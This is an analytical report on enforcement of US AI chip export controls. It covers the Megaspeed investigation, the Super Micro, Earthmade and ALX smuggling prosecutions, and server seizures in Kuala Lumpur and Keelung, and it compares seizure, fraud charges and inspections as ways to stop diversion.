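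The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring found signs that chips were being diverted. Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. In May, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that a supplier can cut off a customer long before any government puts that customer on a public list.

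On 24 June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed together for an end-use check. They interviewed Alice Huang, whom the US government describes as the company's chief executive at the time. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed through this visit. By then Singapore had been investigating the company for four months and the United States for at least six. The Singaporean police interviewed Huang for their own inquiry on the same day and impounded her passport.

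The Justice Department then took over the lead in the American criminal investigation, which it and the Commerce Department confirmed in a joint statement dated 16 November 2026, four days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid the controversy over Megaspeed (Nvidia reinstated him a week later). Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that the departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but Business Today notes that they announced no criminal charges against Megaspeed or Huang.

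On 23 November, a week after the statement and 17 months after the end-use check, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. Exporters need additional licences to supply listed companies, and officials usually refuse them. Senator Maria Cantwell had already accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia's refusal to sell closed one source of supply during those 17 months, but a company's private list does not legally bind other sellers.

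Singapore's investigation also moved slowly, partly because the evidence was abroad. The police wanted to know whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone on to another country, so they needed records from the suppliers and from the places where the servers ended up. The Home Affairs Ministry said Super Micro had provided "limited cooperation". In July 2025, Singapore asked US authorities to help get more from the company. It repeated the request several times from September, but says it received little.

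In February 2026, police concluded that they lacked enough evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

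The location of the evidence may explain why prosecutors charged Aperia's executives while the Megaspeed inquiry stalled. Aperia allegedly promised to use the servers itself and then sold hundreds of them to two other companies in Singapore. If so, local invoices and bank records could prove that the promise was false, wherever the servers went afterwards. The declarations in the Megaspeed investigation were about the servers' destination, so to prove one false, the police would have to show that a particular server had left Malaysia.

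### Counting Megaspeed's chips

Several attempts to trace Megaspeed's chips have produced different answers. The company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, by November 2025. According to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia carried out an audit late that year at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but could not find the other 50,000.

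Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive said the company had "counted every one", but Nvidia has not said how many it found in the warehouses. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to a Bloomberg report that Grunewald cites.

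Nvidia says it has found nearly all of the 50,000 chips, so they are weak evidence of smuggling. But Nvidia sold the chips and would benefit from a reassuring result, so its later count is not strong evidence against smuggling. A count spread over many sites and several weeks is also reliable only if the auditors record serial numbers, because an owner could otherwise move servers between sites and have them counted twice.

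The Information alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Most were H100s and H200s, with some A100s. The report linked Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, to the network, but Reuters said it could not independently verify the allegations, according to Outlook India.

Grunewald traces the figure to two people who know Alice Huang, and says it is unclear how many of these chips were also among Megaspeed's purchases, so the 240,000 and 136,000 chips cannot simply be added. The price of about $31,000 per chip is plausible, since the figures for Megaspeed's imports work out at about $34,000 per chip. The similarity is little evidence that the shipments took place, because anyone estimating their value would probably have started from a similar price.

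If the allegation is true, the network moved about 160 times as many chips as agents held in New Jersey. At eight chips per server, it would have needed 30,000 servers.

Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express, it said recent reports contained claims "not supported by verifiable evidence". Its chief executive said the company takes US export controls "extremely seriously".

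### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

The clearest evidence of chips moving from Southeast Asia to China is a single GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips, which was found in a Shanghai data centre. On 30 November 2026 its builder, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, said it had matched the serial numbers to a sale to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*.

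Gigabyte said it shipped the rack legally in late 2025 as a sample, with all the required export permits, and later made some smaller deliveries to the same customer. The customer, which Gigabyte did not name, had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop supplying it if it confirms a breach.

The serial number shows who first bought the rack and where it is now, but not who resold it, when it left Malaysia or how it crossed the Chinese border. It could not have alerted anyone while the rack was travelling, because someone had to read the number in Shanghai and compare it with Gigabyte's sales records. To use serial numbers for interdiction, a customs officer in Malaysia would need a list of machines that must stay in the country and would have to check the crate against it before departure.

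The rack's size did not prevent the diversion. If a full rack can leave Malaysia unnoticed, an ordinary boxed server should be much easier to move.

Financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai facility associated with Alice Huang. According to similar financing documents cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Such records may be useful because borrowers have to describe expensive equipment to lenders, but the documents usually describe servers that the borrower already has or is about to receive.

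Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, so that officials can monitor the chips and prevent unauthorised re-exports. However, according to The Rakyat Post, the government admits that it has no specific law against re-exporting chips. Since the US rule took effect, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If so, the pause stops diversion through those countries for now, but it also prevents lawful buyers there from getting servers.

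### Fraud charges as a substitute for seizure

Fraud charges protect against diversion much less than seizure does, mainly because they usually come later. Agents in New Jersey had the chips within days of hearing about them. In Singapore, Superphi and NJ Global Financial had been buying servers from Aperia for about nine months before the raids, and police have not reported recovering any.

The raids may have prevented later shipments. The alleged false statements end in February 2025, the month of the first arrests, so if the allegations are true, the raids probably ended Aperia's part in the trade, though other companies may have taken over its customers. The threat of 20 years in prison and the loss of a house could also worry an organiser more than the loss of one consignment of 22 servers.

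Prosecutors now describe the 917 servers as proceeds of crime, and the police seized bank funds in the same investigation. The police could probably have seized the servers too if they had known about them while the servers were still in Singapore. Shanmugam said that the problem was enforcement and that Singapore's laws were adequate for its domestic situation. A tip in mid-2024 might have stopped more servers from leaving than a new statute would have.

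Fraud law would still leave gaps, even with early tips. Suppose a Singapore company buys 50 servers and truthfully names a Malaysian data centre as the user. If the data centre decides a month later to sell them to a company in Shenzhen, nobody has lied in Singapore. Fraud is also harder to prove if the supplier knew the real destination.

Another advantage of seizure is that the police can take a server passing through the airport even when its owner is abroad. The six people under investigation with Megaspeed have stayed out of Singapore, so the police cannot arrest them there even if they find enough evidence.

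Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore was working with the United States on information sharing and a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement". He did not explain how this would work. The arrangement could give Singapore's police the American records they have lacked and help officers learn about suspicious buyers before a shipment arrives. Officers would still need grounds under Singapore law to hold the servers.

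## Servers that were not stopped: the Super Micro, Earthmade and ALX prosecutions

American prosecutors can bring charges under export law, but they often do so after the chips are gone. In three federal cases from 2025 and 2026, defendants allegedly sent AI chips to China for well over a year before the government charged anyone. The largest case involves people associated with Super Micro, a Californian server builder. The company is not a defendant.

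### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in New York unsealed an indictment against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three defendants sold servers to customers in China through a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1. At their direction, Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely presented itself as the end user. The servers' chips included H100s, H200s and B200s. Nobody involved had a licence to send the servers to China.

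The $2.5 billion that news reports often give as the value of the diverted servers is the value of everything Company-1 bought. Prosecutors say "massive quantities" went on to China, but they give a value for only one period. Between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million of servers assembled in the United States allegedly reached China. The total diverted is therefore between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

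Those few weeks account for a fifth of two years' purchases. The rush may have been due to a US rule requiring licences for large chip orders from Southeast Asia, which was due to apply from 15 May 2025. The Trump administration dropped the rule that week.

The shipments must have been bulky. At about $280,000 per eight-chip server, the price in the Earthmade case described below, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers. If each weighed as much as Nvidia's DGX B300 packaged for shipping, they would weigh about 375 tonnes in total, enough to fill several large cargo planes.

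Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun's sentencing is in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court.

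Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The judge moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reports that the lawyer argued the company's response could produce documents useful to the defence. Sun has pleaded guilty, but a jury will have to decide what Liaw knew and did.

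*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes the alleged conduct as a breach of company policy and says the company is cooperating. In August, Supermicro said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### Six border checks

The servers often went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, and from there to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Customs officers could have examined the goods at each of the route's three departures and three arrivals. The Justice Department does not describe the customs papers, so the table's entries on what an officer would have seen are inferences from the alleged route.

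| Border | What an officer would have seen | Reason to stop the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the United States | A manufacturer sending servers to its own site | None in the papers |
| Entering Taiwan | The same manufacturer receiving its own products | None |
| Leaving Taiwan | A sale to an existing company that claimed to be the end user | None, unless the officer had a warning about the buyer |
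| Entering Southeast Asia | The named buyer receiving what it had ordered | Perhaps the size of the orders |
| Leaving Southeast Asia | Unmarked boxes bound for China | The contents, if the officer opened a box and knew the buyer had promised to keep the servers |
| Entering China | The same boxes arriving for a Chinese customer | Probably none, as China does not enforce US export rules |

The United States had the clearest legal power to stop the servers at the first border, where there was the least visible evidence. If the defendants already intended the servers for China, the export was illegal from the start, but an officer could not have learned that from the crate or its papers. The physical evidence was best at the fifth border, but the officers there worked for a government that had not adopted the US rule, and they would also have needed to know what Company-1 had told Super Micro.

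The licence rules of November 2026 would have a limited effect on the first check. An exporter now needs a licence to export to several Southeast Asian countries, but a shipment between two Super Micro sites would still look like an internal transfer unless the papers named the final buyer. The rules would help more if, before granting a licence, BIS asked for proof that the buyer had somewhere to put the servers.

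Super Micro's compliance team put some shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. The compliance team had evidently noticed that Company-1 was buying more servers than it could plausibly run.

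A hold is harder to lift when a second company has to approve the sale. In another prosecution involving Super Micro servers, CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that employees of a chip maker, probably Nvidia, had doubts about an order for 232 servers worth $62 million. The seller put the order on hold and refunded the deposit, which kept the servers from the buyer without customs having to find them. One of the defendants then allegedly asked the same seller for 500 H100s and named a different company in Thailand as the end user, so a smuggler who is refused may just try again with new paperwork.

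### Inspections after delivery

After the spring 2025 shipments, Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August, and the Commerce Department made an end-use check in December. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants presented thousands of non-working replicas in their place.

It is unclear whether the deception fooled the Commerce Department. The U.S. Department of Justice calls it an attempt to pass the inspection, and the indictment followed three months later, so officials may already have distrusted Company-1. The visit also produced new evidence, as Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer and investigators obtained surveillance footage from the warehouse. Like the detention in New Jersey, the check forced people to account for the goods while investigators were watching.

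Even so, the case shows the weakness of checks that rely on counting boxes. Inspectors get much better evidence if they pick servers at random, switch them on and read the serial numbers from the chips themselves. That takes time and a lot of power, since an eight-chip server can draw more than ten kilowatts, but a small sample may be enough. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips, done partly in warehouses, could have the same weakness. Nvidia has not said whether its staff tested the machines.

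The location of the inspections should also have raised questions. A company that buys servers to use them normally installs them quickly, because they lose value and earn nothing in a warehouse. At 10% interest a year, leaving $510 million of hardware in boxes costs more than $4 million a month. A delay can have innocent causes, such as a late power connection, but inspectors can ask to see the data centre under construction.

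Even a perfect inspection in August would have come about three months after the $510 million of servers left, too late to keep them out of China. It could still have stopped Super Micro from selling more servers to Company-1, which is the main protection an end-use check offers once servers have been diverted.

### Earthmade

Agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. He is charged with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. The Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment for *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China, feds say* (2026),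 and court records did not yet list a lawyer for him.

Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui gave manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore. Exporters did not then need a licence to send such servers to either country. Freight forwarders allegedly sent the servers, whose chips included A100s and H100s, on to China.

In one alleged example, Lui ordered 27 H100 servers in January 2024 for $7.614 million (about $282,000 each), according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*. The servers allegedly travelled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

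The email suggests that somebody in a transit state's government learned about the diversion long before the arrest. RedState's *America Builds It, China Gets It* (2026), a partisan commentary on the case, dates the email to two months after the order, or about March 2024, and says the packing list expressly barred sending the chips to China without a licence. If both details are right, an official in Malaysia had a written account of the diversion some 30 months before US agents arrested Lui. The 27 servers were already out of reach, but Earthmade allegedly kept receiving money until October 2024, so a prompt warning to Washington might have stopped later consignments.

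It is unclear why the co-conspirator wrote to the official. The official may have been asking where the servers were, and may have had no local law under which to act on the answer. It is also not known whether the official told the United States.

The 27 servers make up only about 2.5% of the alleged total, and most of the case seems to rest on financial records. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies are normally paid to move goods and don't buy them, so transfers of that size were a warning sign visible to banks but not to customs officers.

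An FBI official said Lui sold the servers to the Chinese government. The reported details of the indictment refer only to a buyer in China, so the evidence for a government customer remains to be seen.

### ALX Solutions

The third case is smaller. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese citizens, with exporting Nvidia chips to China through ALX Solutions, a company in California. Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that the alleged exports were worth tens of millions of dollars and ran from October 2022 to July 2025, almost the entire time the US chip controls had been in force.

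It is unclear what first drew investigators to any of the three businesses. In the Super Micro case, the compliance holds and audits would have left records, and an employee may have spoken to the authorities. The Earthmade indictment cites bank records and emails, but investigators usually obtain those once they have a suspect. More is known about Operation Gatekeeper, in which an interview with a logistics company led agents to the largest consignment.

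### Two to four years

| Case | Alleged start | First arrest or charges | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Earthmade | 2023 | October 2026 | 33 to 45 months |
| ALX | October 2022 | August 2025 | 34 months |

Not every start date is the date of a first shipment. The Super Micro conspiracy allegedly began in October 2023, but Company-1's purchases date from 2024, so at most 26 months passed between the first sale and the first arrest. The range for Earthmade is wide because prosecutors give only the year.

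Investigators did not find larger schemes much sooner. The Super Micro sales were worth at least 25 times as much as the ALX exports, but charges came only about five months faster. The table also includes only schemes that investigators found. Any they have not found have lasted longer or ended without an arrest, so the typical delay for all smuggling is probably longer than the table shows.

Part of the delay comes from having to prove to a jury what each defendant knew, often with messages and bank records from several countries. Seizing a consignment early may alert the organisers before investigators have enough evidence to charge them. In New Jersey, agents managed both to stop the shipment and to build a case by taking the chips first and negotiating with the owners afterwards.

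Smuggled chips can do a lot of computation before anyone is arrested. About ten months passed between the shipments of May 2025 and the first Super Micro arrests. If the $510 million bought 1,800 servers with eight H100s each, that would be 14,400 chips. One customer running all of them together for eight of those months, at 40% of their top speed (a reasonable rate for a large training run), would have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 12 times the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The servers may well have gone to many customers, so this is an upper estimate for any one of them. Still, under a compute cap, a violation of that size could be complete before the first arrest.

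### What a prosecution can still do

Once the chips are running in China, an American court cannot get them back. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia argues diverted servers are often useful only briefly because they get no official support or software updates. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that argument, since it makes leaks seem less harmful and new restrictions less necessary. Lack of support would make repairs harder, but a capable operator can keep a server running without it.

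A prosecution can still deter other people in the trade. Each defendant in the Super Micro case faces up to 20 years in prison on the main export charge, and Lui faces the same maximum. The threat is weaker for someone like Chang, because the United States must first find him and bring him to court. It may be strongest for companies. Super Micro's shares lost a third of their value the day after the indictment, Jacobs reports, although prosecutors had not charged the company. That drop gives directors of other server builders good reason to back their compliance staff.

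Courts can also take the proceeds, but these may be much smaller than the headline figures. Earthmade allegedly received $176 million from the Malaysian companies, but it had to pay manufacturers for the servers. If its margin was 10%, its profit would have been about $18 million before other costs. A court may order a defendant to forfeit more than the profit, but it can collect only the money investigators find.

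The prosecutions may help future interdiction most by showing investigators which freight forwarders repacked the servers and which banks handled the payments. BIS can then restrict those companies, suppliers can refuse their orders, and customs officers can look for their names on new shipments. But prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1, so a supplier relying on the indictment alone would not know which customer to avoid.

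The defendants' messages allegedly discussed where in China the servers would go. American officials have no right to visit those addresses today. If an agreement on a compute cap gave inspectors that right, they could use evidence from an old smuggling case to find chips that nobody intercepted.

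## Seizures by transit states: Kuala Lumpur and Keelung, 2026

In 2026, Malaysia and Taiwan seized AI servers before smugglers could deliver them. Malaysian customs officers found one consignment at Kuala Lumpur International Airport in June and another in October. Taiwanese authorities seized 56 servers from an order of 130, but the other 74 had already gone. Officers in Malaysia and Taiwan held the servers under their own export rules, whereas Singapore's prosecutors have relied on fraud charges.

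### Two consignments at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June, customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in a warehouse in the airport's free trade zone, according to a Bernama report in Malay Mail. AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips* reports that officers found another 30 servers in a warehouse in the same zone on 15 October. Customs gave the values in ringgit, and the dollar totals below are from Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

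| Detail | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) | 49.5 million ringgit (about $12 million) |
| Value per server | about $180,000 | about $400,000 |
| Declared as | "Computer components" | "Electronic components" |
| Origin | Not disclosed | An unnamed Asian country |
| Next destination | An unnamed Asian country | Another unnamed Asian country |

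In both cases, customs called in a Malaysian company to help with the investigation. The company in June was a freight forwarder, while in October officials said only that the company had facilitated the shipment. Neither is necessarily a suspect, and no arrests had been reported in the October case by 28 October. Like the logistics company in New Jersey, a forwarder may know little about what is in the boxes, but it normally has the client's name and instructions for the onward journey.

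Officials cited the continuing investigations as their reason for not disclosing the chip models, the senders or the final buyers. China is the most likely destination. It is also Malaysia's largest trading partner, with 17.7% of the country's trade in 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. That may be another reason officials did not name it.

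The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said in October that the same network was suspected in both seizures. She linked it to at least five cases with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. The two airport seizures alone come to 102.4 million ringgit, so the other three cases involved little hardware unless the total is well above 100 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026) calls all five "attempted smuggling operations", so customs apparently counts no successful deliveries among them. Aspalila did not explain what connects the cases.

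### What the values suggest about the servers

A server in the October consignment was worth more than twice as much as one in the June consignment. At launch prices, eight B200 chips alone cost $240,000 to $320,000, so $400,000 is a plausible price for a complete eight-chip Blackwell server. The June figure is well below the $282,000 that Earthmade allegedly paid for each eight-chip H100 server in 2024. The June servers may have been older, second-hand or fitted with fewer chips, or the consignment may have mixed a few expensive servers with many cheap ones.

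These are only guesses, because customs has not explained how it valued the servers. The value could be too low if officers used the sender's invoice, since someone who disguises servers as components has good reason to understate their price too. It could be too high if they used the price in China.

The number of servers is also a poor guide to the computing power that customs stopped. If every server held eight chips, H100s in June and B200s in October, the June consignment would have contained 576 H100-equivalents and the October one about 550, despite having fewer than half as many servers. Anyone enforcing a compute cap would need to know the chip models, which Malaysian customs has not released.

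### A permit for every shipment, or notice on suspicion?

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 controls goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Goods on its Strategic Items List need a permit to leave the country or pass through it. Section 12 is a catch-all for unlisted goods. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) requires an exporter to notify the authorities 30 days ahead if it has reason to believe that such goods may serve a "restricted activity", or if the authorities have informed it of that risk.

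The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) applied section 12 to AI chips on 14 July 2025. A week earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the United States planned to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025).

The conflicting accounts of the new rule began with the ministry's press statement. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that "all" such movements now needed a permit, and many news reports repeated this. But the statement's next sentence described section 12 as a duty to give notice when misuse is known or suspected.

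The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025, revised that December), supports the narrower version. Anyone who wants to export AI chips or move them through Malaysia must give 30 days' notice if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a restricted activity. This means work that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealings with people engaged in such work. If the ministry then agrees to the shipment, the company applies for a permit.

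The directive requires notice only on suspicion, but MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* advises companies to submit a form for any product that meets or might meet the technical specification. The ministry then tells them whether they need a permit. Neither document requires a permit in every case.

The law firm Rahmat Lim noticed the problem within a month. In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), it read the notice requirement as limited to suspected weapons use, but was unsure whether the ministry would apply it that way. The firm also pointed out that the directive covers chips from any country, even though the ministry presented it as a rule for American ones. The directive applies to any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, which includes the A100 at about 5,000,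 and to any server containing such a chip.

Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* warns that some AI chips may already meet the specifications in the Strategic Items List, and so need a permit whatever their intended use. Customs does not seem to have relied on the list in June, since it investigated the case under section 12.

The limit to weapons-related activity matters more for a trial than for a seizure. To convict someone under section 12, prosecutors would have to connect the servers to weapons of mass destruction or to people working on them, which would be difficult if the buyer were an ordinary Chinese AI company. The smuggler could argue that breaking an American export rule is not a restricted activity.

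Officers at a warehouse can act on less evidence. The bill lets customs officers enter and search premises, seize goods relating to an offence, and recall an aircraft that has already left. It also has a clause on forfeiting goods when there is no prosecution, so the government might be able to keep the servers even if it never convicts anyone.

False declarations may be easier to punish. The directive warns that anyone who falsely declares AI chips can face action under the Strategic Trade Act and other Malaysian laws. If a shipper declares a server as a "component", prosecutors could have a case that doesn't depend on what the final buyer planned to do with it, much as they do with fraud charges in Singapore.

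According to the guideline, an individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit, or both under section 12, and a company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit. These maximums are halved for unknowing violations. The rule also applies in free trade zones.

### What Malaysian law leaves out

Malaysia has admitted that it has no specific law against re-exporting chips, which seems inconsistent with two seizures under the Strategic Trade Act. The explanation is probably that the Act gives officials some control over chips leaving the country, but nothing requires companies to report chips arriving or to keep them in Malaysia.

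Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to the newspaper's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

Without import records, the ministry has no inventory to show that chips are missing, so officials find it hard to notice when chips leave the country unreported. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres and imported chips, then sent them abroad unused, according to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*.

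The ministry and customs are now reviewing past shipments. Johari said on 18 November that they would examine manifests and declarations to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips, and that he had not yet seen documents showing that data-centre tenants had done so, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. The lack of such documents is weak evidence that the tenants did not re-export chips. Both airport consignments were described as components, so a search of the manifests for AI servers would have missed them. Officials would do better to search for the descriptions and companies in the seized papers, as American agents did after the New Jersey tip.

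Johari has proposed a law that would make data centres disclose who operates them, where they are and how many AI chips they import. Customs could then compare these disclosures with outgoing cargo. He said the information would also help the government monitor how data centres use the chips, which current law may not cover. When reporters asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, he said that if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, he could not see which law to investigate it under, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

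### The Keelung servers

In May 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung arrested three people on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan authorities arrest three on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China* reports that authorities seized 50 Super Micro servers that had false documents. The servers were reportedly bound for Hong Kong through Japan, and an earlier batch had already left. These were Taiwan's first arrests connected to the American crackdown on chip smuggling.

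Taiwan was closer to an exporting state than a transit state, because the smugglers had obtained the servers there. The alleged scheme began with an order from Flying Tiger Tech, a Taiwanese server trader. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relies on a Digitimes report about the indictment, Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sells servers with B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, only to approved buyers. Buyers must promise not to resell to sanctioned parties, and orders of eight or more servers trigger an on-site inspection.

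Flying Tiger allegedly obtained approval, said it would install the servers in Taiwan and ordered 130 of them through a distributor. Ordering through the distributor reportedly spared it some of Super Micro's scrutiny. The servers then left in several directions:

| Alleged route | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to China | 16 | Delivered |
| Through Indonesia | 50 | Delivered |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 | Delivered |
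| Declared for Japan | 56 | Seized in Taiwan |

The indictment lists six more seized servers than the May reports did. Investigators may have found the extra six later, or the first figure may have been approximate. Authorities stopped about 43% of the order. At eight chips per server, that would mean they stopped 448 B300s and 592 got through.

The investigation later extended to the suppliers' employees. Taiwanese prosecutors detained two Super Micro employees and barred two other people from leaving the island. In July they detained a senior Nvidia manager. On 24 August they announced an indictment. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reported that it covered nine people, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reported eight. Nine is more likely because the reports based on details of the indictment agree on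 it.

Prosecutors are seeking five years in prison for the Nvidia manager, whom they call the "core figure", for forgery and breach of trust. Bloomberg could not reach him for comment for its report, which The Business Times ran as *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Super Micro of wrongdoing. Nvidia said it would help the authorities resolve the allegations, and Super Micro said it was cooperating. The charges have yet to be tested in court.

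If the allegations are true, insiders defeated the supplier's checks, as they allegedly did in the American Super Micro case. A border check is useful here because it does not depend on the people who approved the sale.

### How officers found the servers

Taiwanese customs held the 56 servers because they lacked an export permit, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the indictment. The officer could therefore stop the shipment without knowing that the servers were going on to China or doubting that they were going to Japan.

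It is unclear how the other 74 servers got past the same requirement. The smugglers might have obtained permits with false information or described the servers as something else. Prosecutors may also have been watching the group by the time it tried to send the last batch, in which case the missing permit was the legal reason for stopping the shipment but not what first drew their attention.

Malaysian customs said both of its finds resulted from inspections but did not say why officers chose those warehouses. Either inspection may have followed a tip. Information from the June investigation is a likely explanation for the October seizure, since customs could by then look for companies and descriptions it already knew. Random checks would have been unlikely to catch the same network twice in just over four months, unless it was moving goods through the airport very often.

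That does not explain the June server seizure, but officers may have been paying particular attention to computer equipment. On 10 June, five days after finding the servers, they stopped a consignment declared as computer spare parts and found 4,760 vape cartridges, suspected of containing methamphetamine, inside computer casings. The two finds could also be a coincidence.

Freight forwarders are another possible source. In October 2025, the ministry and a US State Department programme planned a workshop for 40 people from the logistics industry. The invitation in MITI's *Announcements* (2025) warned that the chip directive made Malaysian forwarders legally responsible for complying with it. The ministry's guideline lists warning signs a forwarder could notice, such as a large order from an unknown company or goods entering a free trade zone with no clear onward destination. A forwarder that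 risks a large fine has a reason to ask questions and perhaps call customs.

The size of the boxes may also have helped. A pallet of 200 kg boxes gives an officer reason to doubt that they contain loose components, but only if the officer looks at the pallet.

### Did the routes move?

In May, Tom's Hardware suggested that smugglers were looking for other routes because Singapore and Malaysia had begun cracking down. The sequence of events is consistent with that explanation. In the earlier American cases, most of the alleged routes ran through Southeast Asia. Singapore's police raided the server companies in February 2025, and Malaysia issued its directive in July. By the following spring, the Keelung group was allegedly sending servers through Japan, whose customs checks have a reputation for strictness.

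But smugglers kept using Malaysia after the directive. The two airport seizures came 11 and 15 months later. If customs is right about the network, it returned to the same free trade zone after losing 72 servers there. The Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai also went to its Malaysian buyer in late 2025, when the directive was already in force.

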